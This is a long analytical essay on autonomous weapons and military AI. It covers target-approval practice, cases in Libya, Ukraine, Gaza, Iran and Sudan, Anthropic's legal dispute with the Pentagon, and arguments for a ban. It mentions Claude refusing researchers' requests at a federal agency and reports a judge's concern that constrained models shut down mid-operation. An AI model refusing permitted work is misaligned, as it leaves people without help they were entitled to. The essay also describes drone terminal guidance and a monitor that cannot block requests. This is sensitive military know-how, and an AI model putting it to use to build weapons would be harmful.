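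The hourly average is also misleading because targets rarely arrive at even intervals. If a proper check takes two minutes and 20 targets an hour arrive at random, each target waits an average of two minutes before the operator starts on it. Some will wait much longer, and the operator will be tempted to shorten the checks. More staff would help. Ten operators sharing the one-minute raid would have 30 seconds for each target, if they could divide the targets without confusion.

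Approval becomes a formality when the operator has no realistic chance of refusing a bad target, for example because there is too little time. It can also be little more than a formality when the operator has three minutes but no information except the software's label, or when a commander treats every refusal as a failure. Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control must mean more than "pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

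A low refusal rate may mean that approval is a formality, or that the software is usually right. Telling which requires knowing how many of the proposed targets are wrong. In the town of 10,000 people with a 5% false-alarm rate, 495 of the 585 people the software marked were civilians, so a competent reviewer would refuse about 85% of its proposals. A reviewer who approved nearly all of them would catch few of the errors. For a radar that tracks missiles coming straight at a ship, approving nearly every proposal may be correct.

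Armed forces could test whether operators exercise control by planting false targets in exercises and counting how many the operators refuse. If operators approve the false targets as often as the real ones, their approval has no effect on what the weapon hits. This test would be more informative than approval times alone, including the disputed reports that operators in Gaza approved targets within seconds.

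### When people are too slow

Armed forces reply that some defences have to fire faster than people can decide, and for a heavy missile attack they are right. Even the Defense Science Board, which criticised Patriot's automation, accepted that such attacks would require a largely automatic design. Patriot also did its main job in Iraq, engaging all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

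But the need for speed depends on the attack as well as the weapon. Crews in Iraq used procedures suited to a mass attack when they faced, on average, one missile every three days. The board recommended giving operators more control. A crew can approve each shot while many friendly aircraft are flying, and switch to automatic fire when a large raid begins.

Automatic missile defence is widely accepted partly because of the speed required, but also because few other things look like an incoming missile, there are usually few civilians nearby, and the defender fires only when something is approaching. Similarly, the British doctrine note of 2011 said that some autonomous operation was probably already achievable against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings, but that this would be of little help on long missions in cities or along coasts.

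The argument from speed gets weaker as these conditions disappear:

- A drone swarm attacking an airfield may leave only seconds, so the argument still applies. Identification is less certain, however, because birds and light aircraft also fly near airfields. That favours narrow limits on height, speed and direction, and closing the airspace if there is time.
- A rocket launcher that fires and drives away may be within reach for only five minutes. Software that finds it quickly is valuable, but an operator can still spend 30 seconds looking at the picture.
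- The orchard munition does not face a deadline of seconds, because its own side chose when to launch it. The usual reason for letting such a weapon attack alone is that the enemy may jam its radio link. That is a real problem, but it is not a shortage of time.

A broader version of the argument, which also appears in the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine, is about the speed of whole campaigns. A headquarters that takes a day to plan a strike may well lose to one that takes an hour. That is a good reason to automate searching, sorting and paperwork, but a particular strike may still be able to wait a minute for a check. Outside missile defence, no public study appears to have tested how much military advantage a force loses by taking that minute. For planned strikes, a force can also add reviewers who work in parallel, so 20 officers could check 20 proposed targets in one minute,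 with the full minute spent on each.

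## What have recent wars shown?

No public evidence proves that a weapon that chose its own target killed a particular person in Libya, Ukraine, Gaza, Iran or Sudan. Some drones in Ukraine probably come close. There is better evidence that people approve targets too fast or rely on bad information that software has passed along. The strongest reports of this come from Gaza and Iran, where the role of the software is disputed.

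### Libya, 2020: the Kargu-2

The claim that an autonomous weapon has already hunted people down comes from one paragraph of a United Nations report on an arms embargo. In 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar in Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It named STM's Kargu-2 as one such system. It said these systems were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

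The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. KPBS (2021) reported that it can operate manually or autonomously.

The passage doesn't establish that a weapon killed anyone autonomously. Because of the word "or", the sentence would be true even if remotely piloted Bayraktar drones had carried out every attack on the convoys. "Programmed to" describes what the munition could do, and its crew may still have flown it by hand. The panel also doesn't describe any specific Kargu-2 attack with a place, time and victim. The date given for the Kargu-2 in its table of embargo violations, 27 May 2020, is when the panel identified the transfer from Turkey.

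Some readers took the next paragraph to mean that there were victims, because it mentions "significant casualties". A press article that the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook applies those words to Haftar's forces, but the panel was referring to Pantsir air-defence systems, which the drones were destroying. The article still concluded that the panel had not explicitly said that anyone died. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis published at West Point, likewise treats the episode as a "possible use".

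STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. That is hard to reconcile with what the panel wrote about the drone's programming, and bad publicity gives the manufacturer a reason to deny that it can attack autonomously. A recovered drone with its flight log, or testimony from its crew, might settle the matter, but neither has become public. The Kargu-2 may well have attacked people in Libya, and may have done so autonomously, but the panel's report shows only that Turkey supplied it and that the panel believed it was capable of autonomous attacks.

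### Ukraine and Russia: after the link is lost

Both armies jam radio links heavily, which gives them a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. The basic technique is terminal guidance, which Ukrainian soldiers call "last-mile navigation":

1. A pilot flies the drone by watching the picture from its camera. Soldiers call this an FPV (first-person-view) drone.
2. The pilot finds a target, such as a lorry, and locks the software onto it.
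3. The software follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it.
4. Near the ground, jamming or a hill cuts the link. The drone carries on to the lorry.

A person has chosen the lorry, so the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American definition, even though nobody controls its last seconds.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. It found that autonomous navigation raised FPV drones' hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Crews had needed eight or nine drones per target and now often need one or two. These figures are consistent, since a 12% hit rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate means 1.3. One company sells a guidance module for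 $50 to $100, so saving even one drone probably pays for it.

The hit rates need to be read with caution because they come from interviews, some with people who make the equipment. CSIS's examples also date from 2024, and both jamming and software have changed since. The rates count a drone as a hit if it reaches the object it aimed at, even if that object is a civilian lorry.

CSIS found that the range of target recognition has also grown, from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat and two kilometres in good conditions. A soldier quoted by Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, described software that spots a target a kilometre away and draws a square round it when the pilot may not see it. In that case the pilot still decides, but with little information besides the square.

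#### Drones that search

Drones that look for a target after losing their link to the operator are harder to classify. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert describes an operator guiding a drone into the right area, after which it "begins searching for and identifying" the target independently. The drone is still semi-autonomous if it is searching for the particular lorry the operator saw, but if it will accept any military lorry, it is autonomous, like the munition over the orchard.

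Ukraine's Hornet drone seems closer to the second description. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a general area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them". According to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), engineers trained the software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Brown did not say whether an operator confirms each target. If nobody does, the Hornet meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

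Russia appears to be moving the same way. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of a Russian drone, the V2U, and said it could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had hardware to examine, but it belongs to one of the warring sides, and a capable computer inside a drone does not show how crews use the drone.

Other sources doubt that weapons of this kind are in use. CSIS found that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield could find, select and engage targets on its own. WGCU reported in November 2026 that people still controlled AI-assisted weapons there remotely. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in dates and definitions. CSIS was looking for a system that does all three steps itself, and a drone that an officer sends to a chosen road to look for lorries may not count. The later accounts of the Hornet suggest that practice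 has changed since CSIS did its interviews, but they rely on outside experts rather than on crews or logs.

In 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. But The Decoder points out that people steered the ground robots by remote control in a comparable operation near Kharkiv in December 2024.

It is also unclear how common the smarter drones are. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the roughly two million it produced that year, and the share today is probably much higher. Neither army publishes how often its drones strike the wrong vehicle after losing contact. The expert who spoke to UNN worried that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make the drone a danger to friendly troops or civilians, and he expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term.

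### Gaza: Lavender and related tools

The reports from Gaza concern software that recommends targets. Israeli officers approved those targets and aircrews bombed them, so autonomy in the weapon is not the issue. The main account is *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him about three tools:

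- Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.
- The Gospel recommended buildings.
- "Where's Daddy?" alerts told officers when a marked man had entered his family home.

The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. The army allowed wide use of the list after staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and judged that about 90% were members. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

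If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not members. That rate is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, so it already accounts for how rare fighters are in the population. But the real error could be larger, because the checkers depended on the same kind of intelligence as the software. One source also complained that the people who trained Lavender used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in their examples.

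At 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. A careful reviewer of such a list should reject about one name in ten, but checking that the target is male catches an error only when the software has marked a woman. It would miss a policeman marked by mistake, or a man using a phone that a fighter once owned.

In Abraham's account, commanders rather than software made several of the deadliest choices. His sources said that in the early weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter, and that it preferred to strike such men at home because they were easier to find there. Families would have died under those rules even if Lavender had made no mistakes. If the officers are right, the software supplied enough names to apply the rules on a very large scale.

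The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

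The denial is incomplete, because a database that merges sources can still rank people, and a rule that analysts must check each target doesn't show how long they spent on it. The Guardian also found a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool for finding members of armed groups and said the military had used it in 2021. He stressed that people made the decisions. The lecture makes it hard to believe that no such tool existed, but it doesn't confirm the numbers or the 20 seconds.

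Accounts from six insiders who describe the same system are fairly good evidence, particularly since the insiders admitted to conduct that reflects badly on them. But they are anonymous and may have seen only some units, and nobody has published the logs. It is unknown how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, how often officers rejected a name, or how long the practice lasted.

### Iran, 2026: the school in Minab

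On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. But a Bloomberg report, published by The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, puts the death toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

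American forces were almost certainly responsible for the strike. Two US officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) in March that a preliminary military inquiry had reached that conclusion, although President Trump had claimed otherwise. But the Pentagon seems not to have released any of the inquiry by early December. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command, which ran the operation, in April. An official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the delay since then was because failures going back years had to be examined. Associated Press (2026) found still no final accounting in July. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Pentagon officials meant to hold the report until after the November elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

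What is known of the findings therefore comes from unnamed officials. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) assembles their account, mostly from Bloomberg's reporting:

1. The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite pictures analysed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that there was a play area by 2017.
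2. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. That database went on listing the site as military.
3. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war. Planners had a matter of days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets, work that would normally have taken much longer.
4. Staff used the Maven Smart System, a program from the American company Palantir, to combine intelligence and put targets in order of priority.
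5. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the site. Their confidence that it was military stayed high throughout.
6. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site.

The fifth step is the most troubling for anyone who relies on human review. Several people checked the target, but they apparently started from the same wrong record, so their agreement was very little evidence that the target was correct. They could easily have checked a second source, because the playground was visible on Google Earth.

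#### Did AI play a part?

The investigation did find a limited role for AI, according to the officials. Bloomberg reported that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with faulty intelligence and old imagery. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not prevent this error. By that account, people checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking. This resembles the automation bias that researchers find in experiments, although nobody has measured it here.

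No published account establishes that AI chose the school or that Maven first proposed it, although the Washington Post reported that Maven generated and prioritised targets in the Iran campaign. The site was already in the database as a military facility, so a planner could have picked it without AI. A similar error occurred without modern AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials used old maps and databases and located the wrong building.

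Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. But a source told Bloomberg that after the strike, the company built tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and check for reasons to disqualify it. The change is sensible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

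CNN reported, citing three sources, that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If so, the software did at least part of what it should have done and people overrode it. This may be consistent with Bloomberg's account, since the platform CNN describes may not be Maven, and an alert that a record is old differs from an alert that a base has become a school. But the two accounts suggest different remedies, because better software would help staff who trusted it too much but do little for staff who were already dismissing its warnings.

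Investigators also looked at other AI models, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, works with Maven to identify points of interest for analysts but does not directly create targets. The officials' accounts do not appear to connect it with the school. (Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons is a separate matter.)

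A UN fact-finding mission blamed people for the strike. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

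The mission's account differs somewhat from Bloomberg's. The mission wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. Both accounts could be true if that intelligence pointed to a building that the database already listed as military. But if the intelligence prompted the strike, the order in which Maven ranked its targets would matter less.

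The unreleased report could settle most of this, including who or what first nominated the site, which alerts appeared on whose screen, and how many minutes each reviewer spent. Until it is released, a fair summary is that a stale record and a rushed review caused the strike, and that misplaced trust in software probably made the review worse, though nobody outside the inquiry can tell by how much. A Tomahawk flies to a place that people have chosen, and nothing in the reports suggests that these two did anything else.

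### Sudan: many drone deaths, little about autonomy

Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to a United Nations figure that WUWM reported in November. Both the army and its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, use them.

The figure is not evidence about autonomy, although it appears in arguments about "killer robots". A crew watching a market through a camera can attack it deliberately, or misread what it sees, without AI. WUWM also says that people remain in control of such drones for now. Ukrainian civilians told reporters that drones had "hunted" them on the way to the shops, but a person was probably steering those drones too.

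The war in Sudan shows that cheap remote weapons can kill large numbers of civilians under full human control, so a rule that only requires a human operator would not have protected these victims. Investigators could learn about autonomy from this war only if they found wreckage with recognition software on board, or evidence that drones kept attacking after losing contact with their operators.

### The cases ranked

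The two questions below need separate answers because a case can be strong evidence on one and useless on the other. For each question, the case ranked first is the strongest public evidence that the answer is yes.

| Case | Was the weapon autonomous? | Did software weaken human judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine and Russia | First. Experts describe drones that search an area and pick targets, but no public logs show that nobody confirmed them | Third. Pilots may rely on a square drawn by software, with no data on how often it misleads them |
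| Libya | Second, but weak. A UN panel reported the capability and described no particular attack | No evidence |
| Gaza | Evidence points to no. Officers approved targets and aircrews bombed them | First. Six insiders describe approvals in about 20 seconds; the Israeli military denies the central claim |
| Iran | Evidence points to no. People chose where the missiles went | Second. Officials say over-reliance on AI contributed; the inquiry is unpublished and Palantir denies fault |
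| Sudan | No evidence. The death toll does not show who selected the targets | No evidence |

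## Can AI companies limit how armed forces use their models?

AI companies can limit military use mainly before they hand over a model, through how they train it, what the contract allows and whether they sell it at all. Once the model runs on a classified network, the supplier may be unable to see how people use it or to switch it off. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its last two restrictions on Claude, one of them on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Two courts have since reached opposite results on that label. Anthropic's competitors accepted terms that seem to add little to existing law and policy.

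### What a supplier can still control

The fullest public account of these controls is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August in Anthropic's lawsuit. It describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, which the Pentagon gets through other companies' platforms.

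A usage policy lists things that customers promise not to do. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin called it "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic cannot enforce it technically and cannot directly see how the department uses the model. A company can sue over a breach only if it finds out about it, and the evidence would probably be classified.

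Technical safeguards are also weaker on Claude Gov than on the commercial version of Claude, where Anthropic can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model that the department is already running. It can offer a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

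Training is different because its effects stay in the model. A model trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them on a network the company cannot reach. That makes training a real limit, but a crude one for weapons, because a request may not show how the answer will be used. A request to mark every lorry in a photograph looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or to a munition.

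Refusing to sell to armed forces is the surest way for a company to keep its model out of weapons. But refusing doesn't affect models the company has already delivered, and it changes little for the armed forces if a competitor sells them an equally good model.

### Google and Project Maven

A company can withdraw from military work, as Google did from Project Maven. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to search drone footage with software, and Google supplied some of the image recognition. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and some resigned. Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and let the contract lapse in 2019.

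The employees got what they asked for, probably because Google needed its engineers far more than the contract. But the project continued with other suppliers and grew into the Maven Smart System that American staff used in the Iran campaign. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the department asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful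 use" term in all its contracts for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. According to the account that Lin accepted as undisputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, or he would designate it a supply chain risk. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, to get Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

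Two days later, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, publicly refused and gave a different reason for each restriction. He objected to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced models are not dependable enough to run them. He said he had offered to work with the department on improving them and that it had not accepted.

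Amodei's restriction covered only fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely". He supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. A gun that picks its own targets while an operator watches is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but it arguably falls outside Amodei's definition.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that he had no legal power to restrict contractors' work for other customers. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported that restriction.

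Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael called Anthropic a hostile party that wanted an "operational veto". The next morning he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two statutes

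Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit judges weighed one company's financial loss against interfering with military purchasing during a war. The final rulings came a month apart.

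| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sabotage by an "adversary" | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers "any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's influence over the model | None once the department has deployed it | Training, and possible updates, are enough |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
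| Procedures the department skipped | The errors mattered | The errors were harmless |
| Result | Designation unlawful, permanent injunction | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The difference in wording explains much of the split. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, and saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. But it held that the statute before it depends on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover a contractor that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

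The courts did disagree about motive and evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two facts that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms. Lin described what are apparently the same events as much less serious. In Lin's account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the refusals. An unnamed executive had raised questions with a software vendor about Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei then told the department that the company did not object.

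The government also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority's remaining point, that training can constrain a model the supplier can no longer access, is technically sound but applies to every laboratory that trains a model to refuse anything. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models, which leaves Anthropic's attitude as the main reason for singling out the company.

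Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

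The full court seems not to have decided by early December. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as binding. Lin's injunction still blocks the other designation, and she also ruled against the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties.

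### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The extract it published allows the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. On testing, it cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. OpenAI said it would provide the models only through the cloud, with its own safety software and with security-cleared staff involved.

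Google reached an agreement for classified work in April 2026. According to press reports, it allows the system to be used for any lawful government purpose, but adds that it should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The agreement reportedly does not let Google veto lawful operational decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard in February.

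Suppose the Pentagon wants a language model to choose targets for a munition that nobody can call back after launch. The law of war does not ban such a weapon outright, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target. A clause that applies only where policy requires human control therefore would not block this use. Anthropic's restriction did not depend on what the law or the directive allowed, so it would have blocked it.

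A lawful-use clause gives the supplier a claim for breach of contract if the department acts illegally, but that is of little use to a company that cannot see how the department uses its model. OpenAI's contract cites the directive by date, which may give it more protection. The White House has ordered a new version, and if that version relaxes the testing rules, OpenAI could argue that its contract preserves the old ones. But the part about human control refers to department policy in general, which the department can rewrite. OpenAI has said that its contract fixes the standards in force when it signed, but only the full text could confirm this.

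The cloud condition could matter more than either clause, because a model that runs only in a data centre cannot guide a munition that has lost its radio link. But the model could still select targets at a headquarters and pass them to a weapon.

In an internal post that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He apologised for the post's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He had also told an interviewer that the wording the Pentagon offered Anthropic contained no meaningful concession, according to a transcript from The Singju Post.

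### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president who chooses the wrong weapons but not the managers of a software company, who may interpret "fully autonomous" differently next year. There is also a practical argument, that a crew defending a ship would have no time to call a company for an exception to a restriction. Michael told the California court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to make such calls in real time. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Washington ruling, in which Judge Gregory Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

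The department also said it had no plans for the contested uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to use AI to develop weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reports. Its refusal to write that limit into a contract is still consistent with the democratic argument, because a government can decline to do something without promising a supplier that it never will.

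Anthropic's best argument is that a company knows how its product fails and may refuse to supply it for a job the product cannot do safely. Refusing does not require the company to direct any operation, and Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the department. His caution is reasonable because accuracy often fell sharply in new surroundings in the experiments on target recognition, although they did not test Claude in a weapon and his statement gave no test results. The argument would weaken if better models passed realistic tests. It also does not cover surveillance, where Amodei objected on principle and would presumably still object if the model were perfectly reliable.

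Punishing a supplier for such a refusal could also make the armed forces less safe. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials argued that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. Engineers who know that a model is unreliable would then have a reason to keep quiet.

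These arguments conflict less than the two sides' statements suggest. An elected government can decide to have a weapon without obliging every company to help build it. The Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* likewise argues that Anthropic was free to choose its customers and the Pentagon to find another vendor. Amodei had offered to help with the transition. The democratic argument supports ending the contract and probably also keeping Claude out of contractors' military systems, where a refusal could disrupt an operation. It does not support cutting Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business.

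If one company had a model that no competitor could match, its refusal to allow a military use would come close to the veto that Hegseth complained about. In February he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. By April, however, agencies were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with advanced cyber skills, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. Congress, rather than the companies, could set limits on autonomous weapons by law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

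## Should autonomous weapons be banned?

The usual arguments for a ban make a stronger case for banning autonomous weapons that hunt people than for banning all autonomous weapons. Few of them apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and the strongest claims of military need are for such guns. People still disagree partly on moral grounds and partly over facts that nobody has measured, especially whether weapons that pick their own targets would kill fewer civilians than people using good software would.

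### Is it wrong for a machine to decide to kill?

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argued that nobody can legitimately delegate the decision to use lethal force to an automated process. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing someone is legitimate only if a person has considered the case and judged the killing justified.
2. Software does not judge in this sense. It compares sensor data with a pattern.
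3. People have no authority to kill without judging, so they cannot pass that authority on to a machine.

It follows that autonomous killing is wrong even if the machine never hits the wrong person. Georgia Hinds of the ICRC agrees. "That's not something that you can fix with better technology," she told NPR in a report carried by WUWM.

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns (2017) based a similar conclusion on human dignity, the idea that each person deserves treatment as an individual and never merely as an object. Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, compared autonomous weapons to a law that makes the death penalty mandatory for everyone who meets certain criteria. With both, the decision to kill someone is made in advance, without anyone considering the particular case. He also valued the soldier who decides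 that an attack is "lawful, but it's awful" and holds fire. In December 1943, for example, the German pilot Franz Stigler could have shot down a damaged Allied bomber but escorted it to safety.

Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, records that several philosophers object to relying on dignity. An obvious objection is that the victim dies whether a human or a machine does the killing. Heyns replied that how a life ends affects its meaning, and that people lose some dignity merely by knowing that an algorithm may one day kill them. But people under artillery fire may not feel that they are treated with any more dignity.

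The dignity argument may also rule out artillery, depending on what dignity requires. Gunners fire at a place on a map, often without seeing who is there, and a shell in flight cannot respond to a white flag. If dignity requires a real chance of mercy, artillery and most bombing violate it too, yet hardly anyone who opposes autonomous weapons wants to ban all artillery. If dignity requires only that someone has judged the particular attack, at that place and time, to be justified, artillery can meet that requirement.

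A landmine fails on either reading, because it kills whoever steps on it, perhaps twenty years after the war, without anyone having made a judgement about that person. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines makes a similar distinction, banning mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by command. States adopted it mainly because mines were killing and maiming so many civilians, so it does not prove that they accepted the dignity argument, but it does show that a rule can separate weapons by whether an operator triggers them.

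The objection therefore applies to mines and to weapons that select individual people, but not to artillery. It applies only weakly to a gun that shoots at missiles. It is less clear whether it applies to the orchard munition, because a commander did judge the attack on the launchers, but up to forty minutes before it happened.

Asaro and Heyns seem to disagree about such cases. Asaro wants a human determination "in each and every case". Heyns requires human deliberation somewhere in the process, but not for every release of force. He accepts that a commander who sends a weapon into an area without civilians has exercised some control. He would ban only weapons that lack meaningful human control.

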